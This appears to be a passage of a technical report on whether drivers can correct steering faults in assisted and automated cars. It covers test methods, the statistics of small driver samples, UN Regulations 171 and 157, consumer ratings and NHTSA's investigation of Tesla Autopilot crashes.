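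**Choosing the fault.** Experts from the companies chose six types of fault and set the size and duration for each car, aiming for faults they rated C0. In one, the front wheels steered from side to side on their own for 2.1 s. In another, the steering wheel jammed for 0.1 or 0.2 s. A third applied a torque of up to 23.5 Nm to the steering wheel. Few drivers could hold a wheel against that torque for long, but it lasted only 0.01 s. The size of a fault therefore has to be considered together with its duration and how quickly it builds up.

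Drivers had to stay between rows of cones on a straight at 80 km/h, around a bend at 50 km/h and through a slalom at 60 km/h. The lane on the straight was 2.75 m wide. A driver failed if a tyre touched the base of a cone after the fault began. Each combination of car and fault needed at least 20 valid runs, and every driver had to pass. This rule comes from the voluntary Code of Practice for driver-assistance systems, which the RESPONSE project developed with European Commission funding.

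An agency recruited men and women aged 20 to 65 who drove at least 2,500 km a year. The researchers invited 28 people for each of the six cars, to allow for absences and invalid runs. They specified that all drivers keep both hands on the wheel and have no other task.

As a cover story, the researchers told the drivers they were recording human driving styles to improve automated cars. A passenger, introduced as the person recording the data, secretly triggered the steering faults. After two practice laps, each person drove six laps, with one fault in the third and another in the sixth. The order of the two faults was random.

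The researchers filmed the tyres and the cones to score each run. They discarded a run if the fault had triggered incorrectly, the speed was too far from the target, or the driver had hit cones unusually often in that part of the course when there was no fault.

Nine of the twelve combinations passed. Two failed because one driver in each left the lane. The remaining combination had only 15 valid runs, too few to pass, although nobody left the lane.

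Excluding people who often hit cones prevents ordinary driving mistakes from counting as effects of the fault. But it also removes some drivers most likely to lose control, so the results describe people who could already handle the course. Using cones to judge failure also means that a driver already close to one side could fail after a small deviation, while one in the middle could pass after a larger one. The drivers who left the lane had not reacted noticeably worse than the others.

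To test lane centering in the same way, engineers would inject torque that rises as high and as fast as the system's limits allow. They would also have to decide whether drivers should have their hands on the wheel, whether drivers should be looking at the road, and whether the car should give a warning.

### What 20 successes out of 20 can show

Suppose that only 85% of drivers could cope with a fault. The chance that 20 randomly chosen drivers would all pass is 0.85²⁰, or about 3.9%. Such a run of luck is unlikely enough that engineers who see 20 passes can claim, with 95% confidence, that more than 85% of drivers would cope. For any share p, the number of drivers n who must all pass follows from:

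pⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln p

If the test allows one driver to fail, it needs more drivers to support the same claim.

| Share of drivers to demonstrate | Drivers needed, no failures | Drivers needed, one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Twenty passes are too few to demonstrate the 90% in the standard's annex, because if exactly 90% of drivers could cope, all 20 would still pass about 12% of the time. They are even further from demonstrating C1, which takes 299 passes without a failure, or the C0 rating that the experts had given the steer-by-wire faults. A 20-driver test can show that an expert rating is badly wrong, but it can't confirm a rating of high controllability.

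The difference matters once many cars are on the road. If a fault occurred 1,000 times a year, drivers would fail to control it 10 times at 99% controllability and 150 times at 85%.

A good design can also fail a small test. Even if 99% of drivers could cope with a fault, at least one person in a group of 20 would fail 18% of the time. In the steer-by-wire tests, only two of 279 valid runs ended outside the lane, which is consistent with faults that 99% of drivers could cope with. These runs can't be treated as one large test, however, because the cars and faults differed and many drivers did two runs.

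A pass or fail label can make test results look more different than they are. In one of the failed tests, 23 of 24 drivers stayed in the lane, which supports a controllability of at least 82% with 95% confidence. The incomplete test, with 15 passes out of 15, supports the same figure, and a successful test with 20 out of 20 supports 86%.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, object to success rates reported alone for this reason. They would accept a rating only if it were reported with the lower confidence limit, the number of trials, the conditions and the definition of failure. Their proposal concerns the backup systems of driverless cars, but the same statistics apply to human drivers.

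A larger sample reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance. If 299 alert drivers correct a steering error, engineers still don't know how many drivers typing on a phone would correct it.

### Steering errors on a closed track and in traffic

Garbacik and colleagues ran their track test to find out whether a steering failure at Level 2 or 3 must be considered inherently uncontrollable. They modified the Jeep to imitate hands-free lane centering and added safeguards so that the experimenters could keep control. Drivers with a hand on the wheel recovered from the 1.7 Nm torque, which took about a third of a second to reach full strength.

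Drivers can therefore control some steering failures, but a carmaker can't use the hands-on result to rate a system that encourages drivers to let go of the wheel. The sample size also limits the claim, because even if all 61 people had recovered from the same error in the same condition, the result would demonstrate only about 95% controllability.

The 1.7 Nm result also shows why a torque limit based on drivers' strength may not be enough. Drivers can hold a wheel against 3 Nm, the example in the NHTSA assessment, if they expect it. But 3 Nm is nearly twice the unexpected torque that drivers recovered from in the Jeep test, although the comparison is rough because the cars were different.

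Witt and colleagues developed the method used in their BMW drives in Phoenix so that engineers could inject steering errors in real traffic before a new system is ready for sale. They turned off hand detection in a car with production lane keeping so that it could imitate a hands-free system. The safety driver in the passenger seat had extra mirrors, driving-school pedals, and switches to make the system available, issue warnings or trigger a drift. BMW's instructors had trained the safety drivers to take control from that seat.

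Participants drove at about 65 to 70 mph (105 to 113 km/h). Each drive had one manual section and three automated ones, each about 10 minutes long, and the car drifted in the first and third automated sections. The drifts happened at set places and only after the safety driver had checked that no vehicle or debris was in the way. The researchers used video to time the drivers' hand movements and first steering inputs, in steps of 17 milliseconds.

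Regular users of Level 2 did not respond significantly faster than people who had never used it. The researchers judged both drifts controllable for everyone, although some participants steered so strongly that the safety driver helped stabilise the car. Drivers who let a wheel cross the lane marking would have failed under the criterion from the cone tests.

Keeping the car in its lane and avoiding a crash are both reasonable criteria for a successful correction. Crossing the line for a moment does no harm when the shoulder is empty, but it could cause a crash beside a lorry or a concrete barrier. Drivers may also take the surroundings into account. In a follow-up study with the same method, they responded significantly faster when the car was close to another object. Engineers therefore need to state the criterion and the surroundings along with the percentage of drivers who succeeded.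 The percentage who stay in the lane is not the same as the percentage who avoid a crash, and neither necessarily matches how much control drivers feel they had.

The results also apply only to this drift combined with the BMW's easily overridden steering, so a stiffer system would need its own test. Since at most 20 people took part, even a 100% success rate would demonstrate controllability of only about 86%.

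### What each test method can show

No single method offers real steering forces, real danger, distracted drivers and sharp errors all at once.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness for steering errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving simulator | Responses to sharp errors, distraction and crashes, with exact repetition | Weak or missing motion, and no physical danger |
| Test track | Real steering forces and car movement, including sharp errors | Drivers expect something to happen, and there is little or no traffic |
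| Disguised human control | Responses in real traffic to a system that is not ready yet | Researchers can safely test only mild errors at suitable moments |
| Computer driver model | Likely results for many combinations of driver, fault and timing | Predictions are unreliable outside the conditions in its data |

In disguised human control, often called the Wizard of Oz method, a person secretly does some or all of the automation's work. In the BMW, the safety driver triggered the errors while the car's lane keeping steered. The method lets researchers study how people understand a system before engineers have finished it. The person can also abort a test when traffic gets too close, which protects everyone but means the tests leave out the most dangerous situations.

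Driver models could reduce the number of experiments needed. Gold (2016), in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, fitted regression equations to 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments. The equations predict takeover time, peak acceleration, minimum time to collision and the probability of a crash. Their inputs include the time budget, traffic density, the driver's age and how many takeovers the driver has already experienced.

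Gold checked the predictions against a new simulator experiment and four experiments by other researchers. The predictions were accurate in most cases, though less so for drivers who braked. Traffic, time budget, practice and age mattered most, while the load from another task had little effect. Differences between drivers also explained much of the variation, so a model can predict a group's average response better than an individual's.

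These models describe Level 3 drivers responding to a takeover request, so they can't predict how a driver corrects a silent steering error while the steering motor resists. The model by Mole and colleagues covers silent errors, but their drivers took over with a paddle. A model for override torque would have to combine the time the driver takes to notice the error, the force the driver applies, and the car's movement.

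Simulating 10,000 virtual drivers provides weaker evidence than testing 10,000 real ones, because every virtual driver comes from the same equations. If the original data included nobody who fell asleep or froze, the simulation won't include such drivers either. Models are most useful for finding the combinations of fault, speed and driver that seem most dangerous, so that researchers can test these with people.

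### Alert volunteers and repeated surprises

People in an experiment know they are being watched. According to the fka report, drivers on a test site are unusually attentive, and a cover story and uneventful laps can't fully prevent this. The BMW tests deliberately covered only attentive drivers. Researchers also sometimes recruit a narrow group. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested stiff, gentle and disconnected steering with 48 people, all aged 20 to 30.

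Alertness could make a large difference to how drivers respond. The NHTSA assessment cites one study in which disengaged drivers took about 0.7 s to steer after a lane departure warning they could hear or feel, while other studies suggest that drivers need around 10 s to refocus on the road. These figures measure different things, but the gap between them shows that results from attentive drivers may not apply to distracted ones. Researchers can distract drivers with a phone task in a simulator or on a track, but drivers who look away because they were told to may still be expecting a problem.

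Only the first fault takes a driver completely by surprise. The steer-by-wire researchers advise against giving anyone more than two different faults, because people begin to expect the next one. In the takeovers that Gold modelled, performance improved logarithmically with repetition, so the earliest repetitions helped the most. Ten drivers who each correct ten errors therefore provide weaker evidence than 100 drivers who each correct one, even though both tests give 100 results.

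Repeated trials are still useful for comparing designs. If each person tries two override torques in random order, researchers can see which one makes a correction easier without differences between people obscuring the effect. To estimate how many drivers would cope with a first emergency, however, researchers need to test people who have not experienced the fault before.

### Missing motion

In a silent failure, the car's sideways movement may first alert the driver, but a static simulator doesn't reproduce that movement. Patel, Jung and Cakir (2025) acknowledge this limitation of their own set-up in *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver*. They used a gaming steering wheel and simulated an automated car that reached its limits where the lane markings were missing. They demonstrate a way to test driver misuse but report no results from participants.

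Drivers probably take longer to notice a silent error in a simulator that doesn't move. This can lead researchers to underestimate controllability, while the drivers' alertness leads them to overestimate it. Researchers cannot assume that the two biases cancel out. Using a moving simulator helps, as does repeating some of the errors on a track to see whether drivers respond at similar times.

### Testing the warning and the steering separately

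Testing the warning and the steering separately can miss a failure caused by their combined delay. In the earlier example, where the automation pulls the car sideways at 1 m/s², a driver who can make a strong correction has about 1.10 s to begin it. Suppose one team tests the warning and finds that the driver reaches the wheel and starts to push after 0.9 s. Another team tests the steering with a driver who is already prepared, and finds that building up the 3.5 Nm needed to override the motor takes 0.35 s. Both results are below the limit, but in the car the delays add up to 1.25 s, so the correction comes too late.

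A test of whether drivers can correct a steering error must require them to notice the error and then turn a steering wheel that resists as it would in the real car. Patel and colleagues had drivers take over by pressing a button, which cannot show whether they could do this.

Testing warnings, override torque and driver state together requires many people. Two warnings, two override torques and two driver states (watching the road or using a phone) make eight combinations. With 20 drivers per combination, each surprised only once, the test needs 160 people. Demonstrating 90% controllability in every combination would require 232 people, and 99% would require 2,392, with no failures in either case. A more practical programme would use driver models and repeated trials to find the worst combinations, then test those with new drivers who don't know that an error is coming.

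## What approval rules and safety ratings require

Outside checks on a carmaker's steering settings depend on where the car is sold. Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations require an authority to approve each type of car before sale, and they recognise one another's approvals. In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars. Rating bodies test cars independently and publish grades, but they can't keep a car off the market.

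### What Regulation 171 lets the driver do

UN Regulation No. 171 covers Level 2 systems. In the introduction, UNECE describes the interface between car and driver as working "in two directions", with the driver operating the system and the system making sure the driver stays engaged.

The driver must be able to switch the system off at any time, and no other continuous steering or speed assistance may then start automatically. The system is off each time the car starts, and only a deliberate action by the driver can turn it on. Steering by the driver overrides the lane centering, and the force needed may not exceed 50 N at the wheel.

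UNECE sets no minimum steering effort for overriding the system, so a car that yields to the weight of a resting hand can comply. It also sets no limit on how long the driver must push before the motor gives way. The system may stay active while the driver overrides it, as long as the driver's input has priority. Cooperative steering is therefore allowed, but a system that switches off when the driver steers can also be approved.

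The 50 N limit comes from the older UN Regulation No. 79 on steering equipment, which applies it to lane centering and emergency steering. In the lane-centering test, the car steers itself round a bend and the test driver pushes the wheel until the car leaves its lane. Engineers record the force, which must stay below the limit. Under a 2021 amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, they may measure it with the car's own sensor or an external device such as a steering robot. The test measures the force needed by someone who has already decided to push, not the time an ordinary driver would take to realise that pushing was necessary.

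### How the car keeps the driver engaged

Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The table gives the latest permitted time for each step at speeds above 10 km/h. Times are counted from the moment the driver lets go or looks away, and assume the driver never responds.

| Step | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First request | 5 s | 5 s |
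| Escalated request | 15 s | 8 s |
| Direct control alert | No fixed time | 13 s |
| Car starts to bring itself to a stop | 25 s | 18 s |

If the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road, it may delay the first hands-on request by up to 5 s, which also delays the later stages. It may also skip stages or start with a stronger one. Under Regulation 79, by comparison, a lane-centering car could wait 15 s before showing a hands-on symbol and 30 s before adding a sound.

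The first hands-on request may be only a symbol, which is reasonable for a driver who is looking ahead. An eyes-on request must also include a sound, vibration or other signal, unless the car detects that the driver has seen the symbol. This requirement matches experimental evidence that drivers doing another task can miss a silent symbol for many seconds.

At 110 km/h, a car travels 550 m in the 18 s before it must begin stopping itself. This response is quick enough for a driver who has fallen ill or asleep but, like the reminders described earlier, far too slow for a sharp steering error.

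The rules for deciding that a driver is watching again are also lenient. The driver must look back at the road for at least 200 milliseconds, which can show where the eyes are pointing but leaves hardly any time to understand the traffic. The look must also be long enough for the situation, and looking at the instrument panel doesn't count. The manufacturer needs a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away for short periods.

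If a driver doesn't respond to the escalated warnings, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. On a motorway, a car that can propose or start lane changes must be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane as it stops, where that is possible and safe. If the car stops itself this way more than once in a journey because the driver wasn't engaged enough, the system must stay unavailable until the car is restarted.

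### Controllability without a number

UNECE's controllability clause requires everything the system does to remain controllable for the driver, including when the system fails or reaches its limits. Manufacturers must account for the driver's likely reaction time. UNECE suggests measures such as limiting the steering output, moving the car within its lane and monitoring the driver. For example, a carmaker could allow sharp steering only while the driver is watching the road.

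The clause doesn't specify a reaction time or what share of drivers must be able to cope. It also uses the phrase "shall be designed to", which UNECE uses for requirements that are hard to verify by measuring performance. For these, the approval authority mainly examines the manufacturer's design and the reasons for it. A plain "shall" marks a requirement that the car must always meet.

UNECE sets numerical limits on how sharply the car may steer. For lane keeping in a passenger car, the manufacturer's specified maximum sideways acceleration may not normally exceed 3 m/s². Jerk, the rate at which sideways acceleration changes, may not exceed 5 m/s³ on average over half a second. The manufacturer may allow more than 3 m/s² if the car shows the driver that a sharp bend is coming, keeps to the speed limit and is not warning the driver to pay attention.

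These limits still permit an error that is very hard to correct. Suppose the car in the earlier examples, with 0.8 m between its side and the lane line, wrongly starts to steer out of its lane on a straight road. Its sideways acceleration rises at 5 m/s³ and reaches 3 m/s² after 0.6 s. By then the car has moved 0.18 m sideways and is travelling sideways at 0.9 m/s. If the acceleration stays at 3 m/s², the car reaches the line 1.0 s after the error began. To keep the car from crossing the line, the driver has to start correcting within about 0.8 s of the start of the error, assuming the correction immediately slows the sideways movement at 3 m/s².

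Suppose the driver of this car must apply the full 50 N to override the motor. In the earlier example, the driver took 0.95 s to build up that much force, so even a driver who started pushing the instant the error began would be too late. The car could meet both the steering and override limits and still leave its lane before the driver could take control.

An authority could refuse to approve such a car under the controllability clause, and drivers can usually override the steering in cars on sale with far less than 50 N. But the numerical limits don't prevent the problem, so protection would depend on the authority's judgment and the manufacturer's restraint.

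### What happens in an approval test

Most of the track tests for Regulation 171 measure what the car can do by itself, so UNECE specifies that the driver must make no corrective steering input. In the basic lane-keeping test, the car drives round a bend with no force on the steering wheel, at 80% to 90% of the maximum sideways acceleration its manufacturer has declared. Another run exceeds that maximum by at least 0.3 m/s². These runs can reveal a system that wanders or suddenly stops steering, but not whether a driver could correct it.

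Manufacturers also have to show that the system achieves its declared performance in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. This figure measures the system's performance, so it is different from the 90% of drivers used to rate a fault as normally controllable. If a car avoids a stationary vehicle in nine runs out of ten, the result doesn't show how many drivers would have avoided it in the tenth.

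Other parts of the approval do involve the driver. The authority must test the override, the warnings and controllability at least once each on a track or road, with details agreed with the manufacturer. It must simulate a failure in at least one component and include aspects that could affect controllability or what the driver is told. It must also check situations at the system's limits that are critical for the driver's control, such as an object that is hard to detect. The manufacturer must provide evidence that its monitoring and warnings are effective.

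This is the closest Regulation 171 comes to testing a complete correction. An authority could ask to see a trial in which ordinary drivers face an unexpected steering error. But UNECE doesn't specify how many drivers must take part, whether the error should surprise them, or how many must succeed. A test engineer who knows which component will fail can check that the wheel gives way to manual force, but that test provides little evidence of how a driver looking at the touchscreen would respond.

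### Hands-free driving and the amendments of 2025 and 2026

The original UN Regulation 171 left its paragraphs on hands-free driving blank. The first major amendment, the 01 series, introduced rules for systems that start manoeuvres themselves and for skipping hands-on requests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). It became binding on 26 September 2025, six months after the UN had circulated it, because no country applying the regulation objected (United Nations, 2025). Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany, and possibly the world, to win approval for a hands-off system under the regulation.

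UN members adopted the next version, the 02 series, in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). If it goes through the same six-month objection period, it will take effect around the turn of the year. The 02 series lets cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation, according to the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group (*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). This applies to hands-off driving on motorways and hands-on driving on all types of road, including city streets.

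These manoeuvres make silent errors harder to recognise. In a car that changes lanes only when the driver asks, any unrequested movement towards the line is suspicious. If the car can also start overtaking on its own, the driver has to work out whether there is a good reason for the movement. The original text already contained a partial remedy, a provision that the car should, where possible, tell the driver about such a manoeuvre at least 3 s in advance. A driver who knows this rule could treat an unannounced movement as a warning sign, though a lorry drifting into the lane might also make the car move without notice.

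Governments also criticised the expansion. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records a January meeting at which China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's representative raised a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that each new version added uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies in the earlier ones. Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but was concerned that more hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres would bring Level 2 too close to automated driving. This objection is serious because the driver has less to do but remains responsible for catching errors.

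A further proposal would extend hands-free driving to "highway-like" roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between opposing traffic and no junctions or pedestrian crossings at road level. At speeds up to 130 km/h on these roads, the system would not have to ask drivers to hold the wheel. It would first have to verify the type of road over at least 500 m or 30 s, and would have to ask for hands on the wheel at least 7 s before the highway-like stretch ended. The working group sent the proposal forward for a vote in November 2026.

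Seven seconds is longer than most drivers need to put their hands on the wheel, although some drivers in experiments have taken much longer. The notice also applies only when the road ends where the system predicted, so it would not help a driver whose hands are in their lap when the car unexpectedly follows a repair seam in the road.

### Regulation 157: ten seconds to respond

At Level 3, the car must drive safely without the driver watching the road. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the system's original speed limit of 60 km/h to 130 km/h. Later supplements cover matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

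While the system is active, the car monitors whether the driver is available. It must have detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or an input to the controls, within the last 30 s. Otherwise it warns the driver at once, and issues a transition demand if the driver doesn't respond within 15 s. It also issues a demand if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. These checks can detect that a driver is asleep or absent, but not that a driver is absorbed in a film.

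The car keeps driving itself throughout the transition demand, which must combine a visual signal with sound, vibration or both, and include a picture of hands on a steering wheel. At the same time, the car must suspend entertainment on its built-in screens, which removes one reason to keep looking away. Within 4 s, the demand must become stronger and include a signal the driver can feel.

If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 s after the demand began. It slows at no more than about 4 m/s², turns on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach. After a severe failure, it may start this manoeuvre immediately. The driver can take over before the car stops, but cannot use the system again until a restart.

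For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), the car covers 361 m in the first 10 s and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². The demand therefore has to begin at least 524 m before the event, and the whole sequence takes about 19 s.

A sudden event doesn't allow this much time. UNECE requires a car approved for 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 m ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 s. The car must issue a transition demand as soon as it detects a situation it can't handle, but it can't count on the driver to respond in time, so it has to brake or steer by itself. Braking to a stop from 130 km/h at 5 m/s² takes about 130 m, which leaves 20 m of the detection range.

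### When steering overrides a Level 3 car

Regulation 157 protects more against accidental override than Regulation 171 does. To override the system, a steering input must exceed a reasonable threshold. The manufacturer specifies both a force and a duration, and the threshold must vary with factors including whether the driver is attentive. A driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road or the mirrors, or if their head is turned mainly towards the driving task.

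The adjustable threshold is the clearest link between driver readiness and override effort in any of these rules. The steering could be easy to override for a driver who is watching the road, and harder for one who bumps the wheel while reaching for a bag. UNECE doesn't set the values, so the manufacturer has to justify them to the organisation that carries out the approval tests, and they may differ widely between cars. The 50 N limit in Regulation 171 allows comparison between cars but ignores the driver's state.

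During a transition demand, the driver may not have to push against the motor, because the car can hand over control when it detects that the driver has taken hold of the wheel in response and is attentive. This removes one source of torque conflict, but an early grip could transfer control before the driver has decided what to do. The camera may also register a brief look at the road as attention before the driver has had time to understand the traffic.

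The driver's other controls have similar safeguards. Braking or accelerating switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the wheel. Without a hand on the wheel, pressing either pedal beyond a set threshold triggers a transition demand, so a driver who presses the brake by accident doesn't leave the car without steering. When the system switches off, the driver must get a sound as well as a visual signal, unless a transition demand with a sound came first. Regulation 171 requires the car to inform the driver of a change in status but lets the manufacturer choose the type of signal.

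The car may also reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This makes sense at Level 3, because a startled driver may swerve before looking. But if the car has detected an obstacle that isn't there, it could resist a driver who is making the correct move.

### What IIHS and Euro NCAP grade

IIHS's safeguard ratings assess how well a Level 2 car discourages misuse, not how well it drives. To get a good rating, a car must monitor both the driver's gaze and whether the hands are on the wheel or ready to take it. It must quickly escalate its reminders in more than one form, slow the car if the driver doesn't respond, and lock out a driver who keeps ignoring them. The driver must start or confirm every lane change. IIHS also prefers cooperative steering.

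In the first round, published in March 2024, 11 of 14 systems were rated poor. Lexus's Teammate with Advanced Drive was the only one rated acceptable, and GM's Super Cruise and a version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were rated marginal. Ford's BlueCruise and both Tesla systems were rated poor. BlueCruise stays on while the driver steers, so cooperative steering was not enough to earn a good overall rating. Carmakers have since changed their software, so these ratings may not apply to cars sold in late 2026.

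Euro NCAP, the European consumer-testing programme, grades assisted driving on motorways separately from its crash-safety stars. The grade depends on how well the car assists, how well it keeps the driver engaged, and what it does in an emergency or if the driver doesn't respond. The engagement part covers driver monitoring, information about the system's status, the accuracy of marketing, and how readily the car lets the driver share the steering.

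The scoring method Euro NCAP introduced in 2020 takes the lower of a car's scores for assistance and driver engagement, then adds its score for emergency backup. A strong assistance score therefore can't compensate for weak engagement. That year, Tesla's Model 3 got 87 out of 100 for assistance, 36 for engagement and 95 for backup. Its total of 131 (36 + 95) earned a grade of "moderate", despite some of the best technical performance in the test. Taking the lower score accounts for the risk that capable automation makes supervision worse. But the total still combines scores for separate features, and doesn't measure how quickly a distracted driver corrects a steering error.

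The two programmes also differ from the UN rules. IIHS marks a car down if it changes lanes without the driver's confirmation, while the recent amendments to Regulation 171 permit such lane changes. A carmaker selling the same system in both markets may have to choose between offering everything the law allows and getting the best rating. The ratings may influence buyers, but only the approval authority can require a change before sale.

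### The United States and China

The United States doesn't apply these UN regulations, and its federal safety standards have no steering-effort limit or attention-warning schedule for Level 2 lane centering. A manufacturer can sell a new system without first showing a federal authority how drivers override it. NHTSA collects reports of certain crashes involving automation and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but this oversight mostly begins after the car is on the road. States have some control over Level 3; Nevada and California, for example, allowed Mercedes's Drive Pilot. IIHS ratings give Level 2 buyers some of the comparison that an approval test might provide elsewhere, but carmakers can choose whether to improve their designs.

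China is moving towards mandatory rules for Level 2. Its industry ministry published a draft standard for combined driver-assistance systems in September 2025, with requirements for monitoring the driver's hands and gaze. China's representative said at the UN meeting in January 2026 that the country was following Regulation 171 closely while developing its own standard. The two sets of rules may still diverge. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Chinese expert said in May that the proposed category of highway-like roads was incompatible with China's road classification. The government controls Level 3 more tightly, by approving individual models.

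A system that meets the UN rules may therefore need different warnings or road limits in China. American buyers may get a version that no authority has approved in advance, even though drivers have the same time to correct an error in each country.

### Do any of these rules test a real correction?

None of these schemes specifies a trial to test whether a representative group of drivers can correct an unexpected steering error in time, given the car's own warnings and steering resistance. The table shows what each scheme checks instead.

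| Scheme | Steering override | Warnings and monitoring | How it treats a complete correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 79 | Force of no more than 50 N, measured on a track | Hands only | No trial with surprised drivers |
| UN Regulation 171 | Force of no more than 50 N | Hands and eyes, with time limits | General duty to keep the car controllable, judged by the authority |
| UN Regulation 157 | Manufacturer's threshold, which varies with attentiveness | Driver availability and a timed transition demand | Car must cope if the driver doesn't respond |
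| IIHS safeguards | Whether lane centering stays on while the driver steers | Hands, eyes, reminders and lockout | Not measured |
| Euro NCAP assisted driving | How readily the driver can share the steering | Monitoring, status and emergency response | Not measured |
| US federal standards | No limit for Level 2 lane centering | No schedule for Level 2 | No approval test before sale |

Regulation 157 addresses this gap best, because it requires a Level 3 car to stay safe even if the driver never responds. A trial of driver corrections is therefore less important at Level 3 than at Level 2, where safety depends on the driver noticing what the car has missed. Regulation 171 lets authorities demand such a trial, but strict and lenient authorities could ask for very different evidence. Other countries recognise the resulting approval, so a lenient decision can affect drivers there too.

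There are good reasons not to require a large driver trial for every approval. By the statistics described earlier, demonstrating 99% controllability for one error in one situation takes 299 drivers without a single failure. Carmakers also change their software often, and repeating such a trial for every update would be slow and expensive. Component tests are quick and repeatable, and they can catch a wheel that is too stiff or a warning that never sounds. A smaller driver trial of the most dangerous errors, repeated when an update changes the steering or the warnings, would be a reasonable compromise.

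Data from cars on the road could fill part of the gap, but the reporting rules leave out the most useful events. Under Regulation 171, manufacturers must notify the authority of serious crashes if the system was on at the time or within the previous 5 s. Each year they also report how far cars have driven with the system active, how often it switched itself off and how often a car had to stop because the driver didn't respond. UNECE doesn't require them to count how often drivers steered against the automation, unless the authority and the manufacturer agree to include it. The annual report may therefore omit a case where a driver corrects a steering error a few centimetres from a lorry.

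## What crash investigations show about driver intervention

Crash investigators study drivers whom controlled trials mostly exclude, such as those who are asleep, drunk or absorbed in a screen. The largest investigation of whether and how drivers intervene concerned Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that follows the traffic ahead. NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021, upgraded it in June 2022 as EA22-002, and closed it in April 2024.

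### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

Investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They studied 446 in detail, using event data recorders, logs and video from the cars. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the investigation's closing document, divides 467 of the crashes into three groups.

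| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the steering | 111 | 0 |
| Car left the road after losing grip, for example in the wet | 145 | 0 |

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) breaks down the remaining 489 crashes. Another vehicle was at fault in 165, and 131 had too little data to judge. In 81, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the crash was unrelated to the inquiry. Another 75 involved the test version of Full Self-Driving, and 37 were classed as "other". The 467 therefore include only crashes that fitted the inquiry's categories, not every crash involving Tesla's automation.

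### Drivers who did nothing and drivers who steered by accident

In most of the frontal crashes, the driver did nothing until it was too late. For 109 of those studied in detail, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 s or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 | 37% |
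| 2 to 5 s | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 s | 8 | 7% |

As in the simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, 5 s is usually enough to stop from motorway speed if the driver brakes hard within about 3 s. Investigators could determine the driver's response in 135 of the real incidents. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all.

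According to NHTSA, an attentive driver would have had time to avoid each of the 211 frontal crashes or make it less severe. Where the hazard was visible for less than 2 s, the driver may only have been able to reduce the impact speed. Drivers can also see a vehicle before they recognise that it has stopped, which is hard to judge from far away. But these limits can't explain why so many drivers did nothing with 5 s or more available. Those drivers had also met Tesla's requirements for showing attention at the time, which fits the evidence that drivers learn to satisfy attention reminders without watching the road.

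In the 111 accidental overrides, some drivers pushed the wheel hard enough to pass the override threshold, and others made repeated small inputs that changed the car's direction. Autosteer switched off but cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 cases that investigators studied in detail, 43 ended in a crash less than 5 s after the override. A car at 110 km/h travels 153 m in 5 s.

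Investigators had to infer that these overrides were accidental, because a driver who took over deliberately and then looked away could leave a similar record. Still, if a car drifted off the road within seconds of an override and there is no sign of an attempt to steer it back, the driver probably did not know that the automated steering was off.

These opposite failures make it hard to choose an override torque from crash data. Some of the accidental overrides might have been prevented by a stiffer wheel, but the drivers who never tried to steer would not have been helped by a lighter one. Neither group noticed a steering error and then struggled to overpower the motor, so the investigation provides little evidence for setting an upper limit on resistance.

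What the car does after an override may matter more. NHTSA found that Tesla's Autosteer resisted manual steering and then switched off, while the rival systems it tested suspended lane centering and then resumed it automatically. NHTSA was concerned that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from steering at all. Automatic resumption might also have saved some drivers who had switched off Autosteer by accident, but only if it happened within a few seconds, before the car was too far out of its lane.

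Drivers had less chance to intervene in the loss-of-grip crashes. Once the tyres lost traction, the car generally left its lane almost immediately and often hit a barrier. An alert driver might have helped most by not using Autosteer on a slippery road, where Tesla recommended against it.

### The 2023 recall and the inquiry into its remedy

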